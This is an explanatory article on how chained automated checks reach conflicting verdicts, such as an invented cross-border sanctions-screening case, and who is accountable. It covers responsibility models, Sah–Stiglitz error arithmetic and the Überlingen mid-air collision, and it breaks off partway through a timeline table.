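# Conflicting verdicts from chained automated systems and who resolves them

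## How automated checks in a chain come to contradict each other

An automated check applies rules or a model to a case and issues a verdict without a person making the decision. Banks use such checks to look for people under sanctions, and welfare agencies use them to decide who qualifies for a payment. Many cases now go through several checks in a row, and the organisations along the chain often choose their own data, rules and software. Sometimes two checks return contradictory verdicts on the same case, and many chains have nobody assigned to resolve the conflict.

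### One payment, two verdicts

An invented customer, Joan Pryce, runs a music shop in Leeds and owes $6,200 to Anton Varga, a violin maker in Budapest. On a Monday morning she enters the payment in Bank A's app, and the bank's software compares both names with lists of people whom British firms may not pay. The *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), from the Wolfsberg Group of thirteen large banks, explains that such software compares strings of text and raises an alert when two are similar enough. Varga's name resembles an entry on a list, but Bank A's staff looked into the resemblance two years ago and put Varga among the names that their software skips. The payment therefore passes the check, and Bank A takes the money from Pryce's account.

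Bank A has no direct relationship with Bank C, where Varga keeps an account, so it routes the dollars through Bank B in New York. Bank B's software compares the same names with American sanctions lists. It uses fuzzy matching, which counts a name as a hit when its spelling, pattern or sound is close to that of a listed name. "Anton Varga" is close to "Antal Vargha", a sanctioned arms broker (also invented), so the software stops the payment.

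Bank B is now holding the money. A reviewer there could tell the two men apart by date of birth, but the payment message doesn't include one. So the reviewer asks Bank A, Bank A asks Pryce, and Pryce has to write to Varga.

| | Can see | Cannot see | Can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pryce | The money has left the account | Bank B's alert, perhaps even Bank B's part in the payment | Bank A |
| Bank A's staff | Their own pass and Bank B's request | Bank B's match settings | Bank B, Pryce |
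| Bank B's reviewer | The payment message and the list entry | Bank A's old file on Varga | Bank A |
| Varga | No money has come | Both banks' verdicts | Pryce, Bank C |

Decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service describe similar cases. In *DRN 5064437*, about Citibank UK, a euro transfer went through, but a correspondent bank held a US dollar transfer for extra checks, including sanctions checks. In *DRN 4178888*, an intermediary bank held a customer's payment from HSBC and asked HSBC for more information. In *DRN 4878532*, another HSBC case, the ombudsman acknowledged that customers may not know an intermediary exists.

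The pass and the stop are both verdicts, meaning outputs that a later step acts on. The checks at the three banks form a veto chain, in which the payment succeeds only if every check passes it. The verdicts conflict because nobody can both forward the money and hold it. Two verdicts also conflict when they rest on incompatible facts, even if staff could act on both.

An arbiter is the person, body or system with both the authority and the duty to settle a conflict. Bank B's reviewer comes close, with the authority to lift the stop, but has a duty only to deal with Bank B's own alert. The Wolfsberg Group asks each bank to set out how its staff should decide alerts, including when information is missing, but this guidance covers each bank separately. Nobody has told the reviewer to find out why Bank A reached a different answer.

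A precedence rule would settle the conflict without an arbiter by fixing in advance which verdict wins. For example, a clearance from the bank with the fuller file could override a name match elsewhere. Pryce's banks have no such rule, only a default outcome, which is whatever happens to a case while the conflict is unsettled. Here the money stays at Bank B. If the reviewer takes five weeks, the effect during that time is the same as a decision to hold the money.

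### Four sources of conflict

The simplest reason checks contradict each other is that they use different data. Bank A has Varga's date of birth on file, while Bank B has only the name. The Wolfsberg Group describes "Good Guys" lists, on which a bank records names that often cause false alarms (stops of cases that should have passed) so that its software does not flag them. In the invented case, only Bank A's list includes Varga.

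Automated checks can contradict each other because they apply different rules or answer different questions, and better data will not remove that kind of conflict. If Bank A checks whether British law forbids the payment and Bank B checks whether American law does, both can be correct and still disagree. The Wolfsberg Group notes that a global bank may decide to screen against American, UN, EU and home-country lists, while a small bank follows the law of the one country where it operates. Each bank also decides which lists its software should match exactly and which fuzzily, so banks that bought the same product can get different results.

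Checks can also disagree because they ran at different times. If a regulator adds a name to a list at noon, Bank A will miss it if it screened at eleven, while Bank B can catch it by screening at one. The banks can disagree even if both screen at one, because outside vendors supply many of the lists and may take a while to pass on the regulator's update.

In a case of mistaken identity, a check matches a person to somebody else's record. Bank B's stop would be right for Vargha, the arms broker. The two banks could have applied the same rule to the same list at the same minute and still disagreed, because the fault lies in the link between the person and the record. The Wolfsberg Group therefore insists that an alert is only a first step, which further information has to confirm or discount.

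Real conflicts combine these sources. The conflict over Pryce's payment involves both mistaken identity, which Bank A's extra data could have prevented, and different lists. Separating the sources is useful because they have different remedies. A date of birth in the payment message would clear Varga, but it would not help a payee whom American law actually bars and British law does not.

A conflict also doesn't imply an error, since both banks may be right, as with the two countries' laws. A check can be wrong without causing a conflict. If Bank A had stopped the payment by mistake, Bank B would never have received it, and the false alarm would have stayed inside one organisation.

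Faults that checks share are harder to notice than conflicts, because a conflict gives somebody a reason to look. Suppose Banks A, B and C all buy their sanctions lists from one vendor, and the vendor accidentally drops a man's entry. All three then pass a payment to him, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Checks that use machine learning can share faults too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how large companies train general-purpose models that smaller firms then use as they are or adapt. Two checks with different owners can therefore inherit the same flaw.

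### How a conflict ends

European banks used to screen the payer and the payee on each transfer. This flagged a very large number of transfers, and staff found that most of the flags were wrong. Instant transfers leave no time for staff to review flags, so banks simply rejected the flagged ones, following the strictest verdict even though nobody had judged it more reliable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) comes close to setting a precedence rule for such conflicts. Each bank must check its own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to those lists. While an instant euro transfer is under way, neither the payer's bank nor the payee's bank may repeat that check. Each bank's verdict on its own customers therefore takes precedence. But the ban on repeat checks covers only the EU's own asset freezes and its prohibitions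 on making funds available. Banks may still screen a transfer against other lists, such as American ones, so a conflict like Pryce's could occur again.

The same law sets a default outcome. If the payer's bank receives no confirmation within ten seconds that the money has arrived, it must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state. Under this rule, Pryce would have had the $6,200 back within seconds.

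A conflict can also go to an arbiter, who may be the customer. Under European Union rules, a bank compares the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorises a transfer. If the two do not match, the bank must warn the payer but must not stop them from going ahead. A payer who goes ahead generally bears the loss if the money reaches the wrong person, provided the bank did its part properly.

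Sometimes the last verdict takes effect only because it came last. In payments, the last verdict is usually also the strictest, since a stop prevents any later check from running. It can be more lenient when a later step overwrites an earlier one. Suppose one program marks a customer record "blocked" in the evening and another marks it "active" overnight. Staff then act on "active" in the morning, although nobody decided that the second program's verdict was more reliable.

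In the remaining outcome, the affected person has to disprove one of the verdicts. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5567002*, the partner bank of the payment firm Wise held a transfer for sanctions checks, and Wise asked the customer for information to pass on. The customer reported spending at least an hour a day chasing the payment. An investigator found that Wise had done nothing wrong. That may well be correct, but it leaves the customer, who has the least access to the evidence, to settle the conflict.

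### Who answers for the outcome

Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability needs an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum can question, judge and possibly punish the actor. Responsibility is about who brought about an outcome, which in formal models depends on who could have prevented it. Liability is the legal question of who must pay compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and then miss what is useful in the idea of answering for something. The three are easy to distinguish in Pryce's case, where Bank B caused the delay but may owe nobody any money for it, and Bank A has to deal with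 the complaint.

The forums that hear such complaints have limited reach. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5243517*, the ombudsman could examine Santander and the intermediary acting for it, but could not comment on the recipient's bank. The customer may also not get a full explanation. In *DRN 5588007*, where Santander itself had stopped the funds, the ombudsman held that some of the information was too sensitive to share with the customer, and declined to blame Santander for delays while it waited for third parties to reply.

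American law settles part of the question by defining which delays count as errors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for resolving errors*, a consumer who sends money abroad has 180 days after the promised date to report an error, and the provider then has 90 days to investigate. Late arrival normally counts as an error, but not if the delay came from a necessary investigation, by the provider or a third party, under the provider's fraud screening or under sanctions law. The sender of a payment like Pryce's would receive a written explanation and probably no remedy, though there is some room to dispute whether the investigation was necessary.

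The difficulty of assigning responsibility is older than automated checks. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected two usual answers, that responsibility lies with those at the top of the hierarchy or with the group as a whole. The first hardly applies to a chain of separate firms, because no one is at the top. He preferred to judge each person individually, and wrote in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

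Each part of the test has a matching excuse, and all of them appear in Pryce's chain. Bank A's staff did not cause the stop, Bank B's reviewer did not know Varga's date of birth, and Bank B's managers had to obey American law. But Thompson argues that excuses need examining, and that individuals remain personally responsible more often than people suppose. Bank A's staff, for example, had the date of birth on file and could perhaps have sent it with the payment.

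Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996, describing four barriers to accountability that Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited. One is the problem of many hands, since many teams build software and each system may depend on others that are unreliable or fit together badly. Another is treating "bugs" as inevitable, in Nissenbaum's words the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". The third is blaming the computer, which cannot be held accountable. The fourth is that software firms own their products but disclaim liability for them, often through terms of service. A bank that dismisses false matches as an unavoidable result of fuzzy matching is treating bugs as inevitable, and a clerk who tells Pryce that "the system flagged it" is blaming the computer.

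People can also blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an automatic system started emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut the pumps off. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they lacked information that the automatic system had, and newspapers still led with human error.

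The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. The angle of attack then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right move, but it set the warning off again.

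Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, heavily publicised accidents, and writes about public perceptions of blame, chiefly in the United States, rather than legal liability. After a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. A delayed payment gets no press coverage, but if Bank B's reviewer released a payment that did reach an arms broker, the case would be much closer to those Elish describes.

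### The same questions for AI agents

An AI agent is a language-model system that uses tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. In a pipeline, several agents work on the same case in turn. One might read Varga's invoice, another look for signs of fraud, and another release the money. Each passes its result on in a handoff. Some pipelines also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and combines the results.

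Agents in a pipeline can disagree for the same reasons banks do. They may have different documents or instructions, look something up at different times, or confuse two people with similar names. If they run on the same underlying model, they may also share a fault and agree on a wrong verdict. Many people are involved before the pipeline starts. Cooper and colleagues point out that building even a single model involves separate groups who choose the data, design the training and monitor the result.

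An orchestrator settles conflicts between agents only if somebody has told it to. Otherwise it may just combine whatever it receives. The software in Pryce's banks returns a pass or a stop, but an agent's verdict may be a paragraph of prose, which the next agent can treat as a ruling or as advice. Two agents can then contradict each other without any record of the conflict.

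## Mathematical models of chained decisions

Bank B stopped a payment that it should have passed. Economists have modelled how often a chain of fallible checks makes that kind of mistake, and computer scientists have modelled which of the parties could have prevented it. Together, their results show that a veto chain catches bad cases very well, but when it stops a good one, often no party could have let it through alone.

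### How errors combine

Suppose four checks examine each payment, each wrongly stops 2% of good payments, and their errors are independent. A good payment gets through a veto chain only if all four checks pass it, which happens with probability 0.98^4, or about 92.2%. The chain therefore stops about 7.8% of good payments, nearly four times as many as a single check would. But if each check wrongly passes 10% of bad payments, the chain passes only 0.1^4, or 0.01%, of them.

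Under the reverse rule, a payment goes through if it passes any one of the four checks. A good payment is then blocked only if all four stop it, which happens about 16 times in 100 million. But all four must also stop a bad payment to block it, so the probability that a bad payment gets through is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%.

When bad cases are rare, percentages make it hard to see how lopsided the trade-off becomes. Suppose a veto chain screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are bad, and checks are added to it one at a time.

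| Checks in the chain | Good payments stopped | Bad payments passed | Good payments the newest check stops for each bad one it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,980 | 100 | 22 |
| 2 | 39,560 | 10 | 218 |
| 3 | 58,749 | 1 | about 2,100 |
| 4 | 77,554 | 0.1 | about 20,900 |

With four checks, about 99 of every 100 stops are false alarms. The owner of the fourth check may not notice anything odd, because that check's own false-alarm rate is still 2%.

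In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared the same two rules for investment projects instead of payments. In their hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it likes to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In their polyarchy, two firms work separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. If a single evaluator accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

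The difference between those two figures is 2p(1 − p), the probability that the two evaluators disagree. Both structures give the same result when the evaluators agree, but when they disagree, the polyarchy accepts the project and the hierarchy rejects it. An organisation that chooses one of these structures is therefore also choosing which verdict takes precedence, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

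Which rule is better depends on whether cases with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. Call the share of good cases a, the gain from accepting a good case G and the loss from accepting a bad one L. If an evaluator accepts good cases with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, the polyarchy does better when

a × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × L × p₂(1 − p₂).

With the payment figures, when two checks disagree, the system should let the payment through unless the loss from a bad payment is more than 218 times the gain from a good one. This is the same 218 as in the table, because adding a second veto involves the same tradeoff. The loss may well be that large for a payment to an arms broker, but not for a duplicate refund of a train ticket.

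The results so far assume fixed error rates. Sah and Stiglitz also let each evaluator choose how good a project must look before accepting it. Firms in a polyarchy then set a higher bar than bureaus in a hierarchy, because nobody rechecks what a firm accepts and because the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it receives. In their worked example, the polyarchy becomes the better arrangement when most projects are bad, which reverses an earlier result.

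Chains of separately owned checks fit neither model well. As in the hierarchy, all of Pryce's banks must pass the payment. But each bank sets its own standard, as the polyarchy's firms do, and nobody sets the standards for the good of the whole chain. A bank that faces a fine for passing a bad payment and no penalty for stopping a good one has reason to set a strict standard, whatever the other banks do.

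There are also rules between the two extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz studied groups of n evaluators that accept a project when at least k of them approve. Their formula gives these figures for the four independent checks:

| Passes needed | Good payments stopped | Bad payments passed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.8% | 0.01% |
| Three of four | 0.23% | 0.37% |
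| Two of four | 0.003% | 5.2% |
| One of four | 0.000016% | 34% |

Requiring three passes out of four produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single check, and about a thirtieth of the veto chain's false alarms. The best value of k depends on the cases and the evaluators. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a simple majority is best when an evaluator's two error rates are equal and the average unscreened project has a value of zero. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that organisations with a pure hierarchy or polyarchy are usually using a suboptimal rule.

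One reason to use a veto chain anyway is that it takes less work. Every member of a committee evaluates every project, while a hierarchy drops a project as soon as it is rejected. In the four-check chain, a bad payment meets only 1.1 checks on average. A committee also needs somebody to collect and count the verdicts. In Pryce's chain, the first decision to stop a payment halts the money, so a bank further along cannot outvote that decision.

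These calculations assume independent errors, as Sah and Stiglitz do, but checks that share a vendor's list or an underlying model violate that assumption. Four checks that always err together are equivalent to one check, which stops 2% of good payments and passes 10% of bad ones. Suppose instead that the four checks return a common verdict on only one payment in ten, with the same error rates, and work independently on the rest. The veto chain then passes about 1% of bad payments, a hundred times the independent figure, and still stops 7.2% of good ones, only slightly fewer than before. Conflicts also become rarer, because checks that return a common verdict cannot disagree, so anyone judging the chain by its conflict rate would mistake this for an improvement.

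### Who could have prevented the outcome

Error rates do not determine who is responsible for a particular mistake. Naumov and Tao (2025) use decision trees to address this problem in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. At each branching point, one agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) chooses the next step, knowing every earlier choice. Each path ends in an outcome, such as "accept" or "reject".

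For each agent and each outcome, some points in the tree are winning, meaning that from there the agent can guarantee the outcome whatever the others do. To find them, start at the ends of the tree and work backwards:

- An endpoint is winning if it has the desired outcome.
- A point where the agent itself chooses is winning if at least one branch leads to a winning point.
- A point where somebody else chooses is winning only if every branch leads to a winning point.

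An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, that agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. This definition is a strict reading of the old philosophical principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. There is diffusion of responsibility when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, and a responsibility gap when no agent is.

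A dictator at a given point in the tree can guarantee any outcome still possible from there. In an elected dictatorship, every path passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though the dictator may differ between paths.

Naumov and Tao illustrate this with the US Constitution, treating Congress as one agent. Congress can kill a bill or send it to the President, who can sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die. If it lets the bill die, both are responsible, because the President could have guaranteed a law by signing and Congress could have guaranteed one by overriding. Congress is also a dictator from the start, since it can kill any bill at once and enact any bill by overriding a veto. The President is not responsible for a law that he or she signs, because Congress could have enacted it anyway.

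The main theorem is that any mechanism without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem's converse is false, because the Constitution has both a dictator and diffusion.

In the proof, Naumov and Tao first show that merging redundant points in the tree, such as two consecutive choices by the same agent, changes neither who is responsible nor who is a dictator. They then consider the smallest equivalent tree. If an early agent could have ruled out an outcome but did not, and a different agent later chose it when another was available, both could have prevented it, so there is diffusion. In a tree without diffusion, therefore, no agent can rule out early an outcome that a different agent later chooses. Every outcome must stay open until the last choice on each path, and whoever makes that choice is a dictator.

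With three or more agents, no single agent needs to hold all the power from the start. In a hypothetical colonial constitution, the assembly sends a bill to the governor or the king, and the governor either returns it to the assembly or forwards it to the king. Whoever receives the bill last decides alone. A payment chain could similarly use a routing step to choose who decides a case without deciding the case itself.

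In a companion paper on the opposite problem, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that a mechanism for yes-or-no decisions has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, provided that every agent knows all earlier choices. The result also holds when agents choose simultaneously. It fails when there is a third possible outcome, because an agent may then be able to block any single outcome without being able to impose one.

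### Three designs for a chain

Naumov and Tao's definitions are easy to apply to automated checks, although their papers do not discuss them. The results for the three designs below are derived here, not taken from those papers. Each design has two outcomes, accept and reject, and each check receives the earlier verdicts before it runs.

In a veto chain, every check is responsible for an acceptance, since any of them could have stopped the case. If the last check stops the case, it alone is responsible for the rejection. If an earlier check stops it, nobody is responsible. That check could not have guaranteed acceptance, because a later one might have stopped the case too, and the later checks never had a decision to make. Bank B is in the middle of Pryce's chain, so by this definition nobody is responsible for the stop.

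*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the same structure in death penalty clemency. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support clemency. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have saved the prisoner by itself either, since the governor might have refused. If the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution, whichever of them decides first.

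A second design has two checks and an arbiter who decides only when they disagree.

| First check | Second check | Arbiter | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Not involved | Nobody |
| Stop | Stop | Not involved | Nobody |
| Pass | Stop | Accepts | Arbiter |
| Pass | Stop | Rejects | Arbiter and second check |
| Stop | Pass | Accepts | Arbiter and second check |
| Stop | Pass | Rejects | Arbiter |

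In the first row, the second check could not have stopped the case on its own, because disagreeing with the first check would only have sent the case to the arbiter, who might have accepted it. When the checks disagree and the arbiter sides with the second, the second check shares responsibility because it could have settled the case by agreeing with the first.

Naumov and Tao analyse a similar design, a Senate with two members who vote by paper ballot and a Vice President who breaks ties. The Vice President alone is responsible for every disputed vote, because neither senator can respond to the other's choice. Hiding the first verdict from the second check would have the same effect. It would not close the responsibility gap when the checks agree, which includes every case where a shared fault has misled both.

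The third design sends every case, with all its verdicts, to a final decider who can accept or reject it. No check can guarantee an outcome and the decider can guarantee either one, so the decider alone is responsible every time. This requires the decider to receive every case, but many review desks handle only stops. If such a desk can release any stopped payment, it is responsible for the stops it upholds, but nobody is responsible for a bad payment that every check passed, because no check could have been sure that the desk would uphold a stop. Adding an appeal against stops therefore moves the gap in responsibility from false alarms to bad cases that get through.

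A reader can work through designs of this size by hand, but larger ones are difficult because a full tree can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a compact formula describes the mechanism instead, testing the mechanism for diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing for gaps is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists believe that both classes are harder than NP, which contains many well-known puzzles with no known fast solution.

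### Where the assumptions fail

Pryce's chain most obviously breaks the assumption of perfect information. Bank B's reviewer can release or hold the money at will, so if those are the outcomes, the reviewer is a dictator. But the outcome that matters is whether the violin maker gets paid and the arms broker does not, and without a date of birth, the reviewer does not know which choice achieves that.

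Naumov and Tao deal with such cases by requiring that an agent also know how to bring an outcome about. In their example of drawing straws, Bob could take the long straw but cannot tell which one it is. Under this stricter definition, a mechanism has no gap if every path goes through somebody who knows how to bring about either outcome. An arbiter who has authority over a case but no access to the file does not meet that condition.

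Responsibility also depends on the order of decisions. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. If they choose costumes simultaneously and end up in three different colours, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, both men are responsible for any mismatch. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible. In real chains, checks often run in parallel or in an order that varies from case to case, so responsibility for the same pair of verdicts can depend on their timing.

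Simultaneous choice is also an exception to the diffusion theorem. A majority vote by paper ballot has neither diffusion nor a dictator, but it has a gap, because no single voter can guarantee the result.

A more serious problem is that the model leaves out chance, while real networks fail at random and language models can answer the same question differently on different runs. If one transfer in a million fails after the last bank has passed it, that bank can no longer guarantee that a payment arrives, so on a strict reading it is not responsible even for payments that it stops itself. A usable definition would have to be based on how much an agent could have changed the odds.

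Defining responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome is also debatable. Jiang and Naumov recount how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. By their definition, the uncle is responsible because driving on would have avoided the collision, and the lorry driver is not because by then braking would have made no difference. To judge responsibility, most people would also want to know why the lorry was following so closely. These papers quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for the principle, but Mohsen and Naumov (2026) note in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that he constructed cases in which it fails.

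They also describe an alternative definition, under which an agent is responsible if its step removed the last chance of a different outcome. When agents act in sequence, at most one of them can meet this condition. For Pryce's payment, that agent is Bank B, which matches common sense. But when every check passes a bad payment, this definition holds only the last check responsible, which seems too lenient on the others.

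The models also leave out duties. A contract or law can make a party accountable for an outcome it had no power to prevent. Even when there is a responsibility gap in the mathematical sense, meaning that power alone does not identify a responsible party, someone can still be appointed to answer for the outcome.

Diffusion of responsibility may not be a fault. Naumov and Tao count it as one because each party can blame the others, but Mohsen and Naumov treat nearly the same property as a safeguard. A mechanism has k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k agents responsible for it, and two-oversight protects against a single rogue agent. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if k-oversight is possible under some division of the choices among agents, it is possible with only k agents, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding the division.

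The algorithm ranks each point in the tree by how many avoidable missteps separate it from certain harm, then gives each agent all the points of one rank. The process can drop only one rank at a time, and every point has a move that avoids a drop. Harm therefore requires a misstep by each of the k agents.

The same ranking gives very different results for a veto chain, depending on the harm. If the harm is passing a bad payment, four checks provide four-oversight, since all four must fail. A single mistaken veto is enough to stop a good payment, and dividing the checks differently closes that gap only if one owner gets them all. Separate organisations would have to change the chain, for example by adding a final decider.

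K-oversight counts the parties that have the power to intervene. If four checks rely on the same faulty list, all four may pass a bad payment that each had the power to stop. Whether AI agents make less effort when others could step in is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Is a single decider worth the cost?

Of the three designs, only a final decider always leaves exactly one responsible party. Error rates then depend on how the decider uses the verdicts. A decider who ignores them and is no more accurate than a single check brings the error rates back to 2% and 10%. One who follows the three-of-four rule by default keeps them at 0.23% and 0.37%, and is still solely responsible because the decider is free to overrule it.

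Workload is a bigger problem if the decider is a person. If all four checks examine each of the million payments, they disagree on roughly 78,000. At five minutes each, reviewing only the disagreements would take about 6,500 hours. Reviewing all the payments would take over 83,000 hours, and most of the extra time would go on payments that nobody disputes. A person with that workload would soon approve cases without reading them. They would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, formally responsible for every decision but with little real control over the outcomes.

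Results also depend more on who holds power when it is concentrated. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the authority to appoint them is more centralised, partly because a very capable decision maker does more good in such a system. A poor one presumably does more harm. Similar effects would apply to a final decider over payments.

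These drawbacks seem acceptable where disputed cases are few and mistakes are hard to undo. For high volumes, an elected dictatorship in which different parties decide different cases looks more practical. For example, a rule could send each doubtful name match to the bank that knows the payee and make that bank's verdict final either way. Each case would then have one responsible party, and no single desk would have to review them all.

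### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much more sweeping claim. They argue that when AI agents are autonomous enough and work in a loop with people, no division of responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They set four conditions for legitimacy:

- An agent bears responsibility only if its action affected the outcome.
- Its share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and knew.
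- At least one agent bears more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. In the medical example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent has a compound autonomy score, which is the product of two fractions. The first measures how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the second measures how much of the agent's beliefs the supervisor's beliefs leave unexplained. The theorem uses the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops.

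The threshold, or horizon, is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop. For a loop of three it is about 0.67. For some outcomes, only members of the loop can have had an effect, so only they can bear responsibility. If the lowest score is 0.7, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 0.3, so each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together the three can bear at most 90%, which leaves at least 10% that nobody bears.

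Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that outsiders bear no responsibility relies on the claim that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which members of the loop respond. But the action can change the information those rules act on. For example, a vendor that supplies a sanctions list or a customer who types in a name affects the result without belonging to the loop. The proof therefore works only for loops that receive no outside input.

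The proof of the limit on foresight is also flawed. It shows, at most, that members have little information about what the others will do. The conclusion that none of them can give the outcome a high probability does not follow when the outcome is common. If a loop approves 95% of applications, anyone can predict an approval with 95% confidence without knowing how its members decide.

Even without AI, the conditions can be impossible to satisfy together when an outcome is unlikely. If one person knowingly takes a one-in-six risk of killing somebody, and does kill them, that person's share cannot exceed one-sixth. But the shares must add up to 100%, and nobody else is involved. This example also undermines the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon. In arguing for that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the individual limits add up to at least 100%, which is what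 they need to show.

They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the boundary appeared exactly where the formula predicts. None of the data came from a real system, so the test checks only that the model is consistent with itself, as they acknowledge.

Few real pipelines would cross the horizon even if the theorem held. Chains that run in one direction are exempt because they have no loops. Many AI pipelines do have loops, for instance where a person sends a draft back for revision. But for a loop of three to exceed the threshold of 0.67, more than two-thirds of each AI agent's actions would have to be ones its supervisor would hardly ever choose. An operator would normally switch off such an agent well before the question of dividing blame arose. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's worked examples, the medical system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621,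 both below the threshold. They had to raise the trading agents' autonomy artificially to produce a case above it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga identify three choices for an organisation whose systems loop. It can reduce its agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or make a named overseer answer for outcomes that the overseer neither caused nor foresaw. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and point to the legal rule that lets a court hold several defendants liable together for an indivisible harm. Naming an overseer is less unfair if that person can change the outcome. An arbiter with authority over the case and access to the file can do that, and has a reasonable chance of foreseeing the outcome.

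## Aviation investigations into a mid-air collision and a halted flight-plan system

Mathematical models can show who could have prevented an outcome, but only if somebody has already listed the possible choices. Accident investigators work backwards from the outcome, and in aviation they often have recordings accurate to the second. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew received opposite instructions from a controller and a computer. In 2023, British air traffic control lost its automatic flight-plan processing because a computer misread one valid route.

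Investigations like these are strong evidence of how a conflict leads to harm, but they are a poor guide to how often conflicts happen, because they usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong. If a crew receives contradictory instructions and lands safely, the only record may be a brief log entry.

### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where and how high to fly. If a controller misses a conflict, pilots still have the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an on-board computer that works without ground equipment. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how TCAS works.

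TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and every second it updates the time left until closest approach. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain. A loudspeaker announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre yet.

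If the two aircraft still look likely to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilot should respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

The advice would be useless if both aircraft climbed, so the two computers coordinate by radio to select opposite directions. They avoid making the flight paths cross where possible, so the lower aircraft usually descends. If both computers select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address has to switch. This precedence rule covers only conflicts between TCAS units, and it has no effect unless the pilots follow the resulting advice.

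### The last minute over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near the German town of Überlingen. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace.

Only one controller was working, because his colleague was resting. Technicians were upgrading the radar system, which left him without a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger at 21:33:24 UTC and tried to call Zurich, but the direct lines were out of service.

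The BFU reconstructed what followed from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
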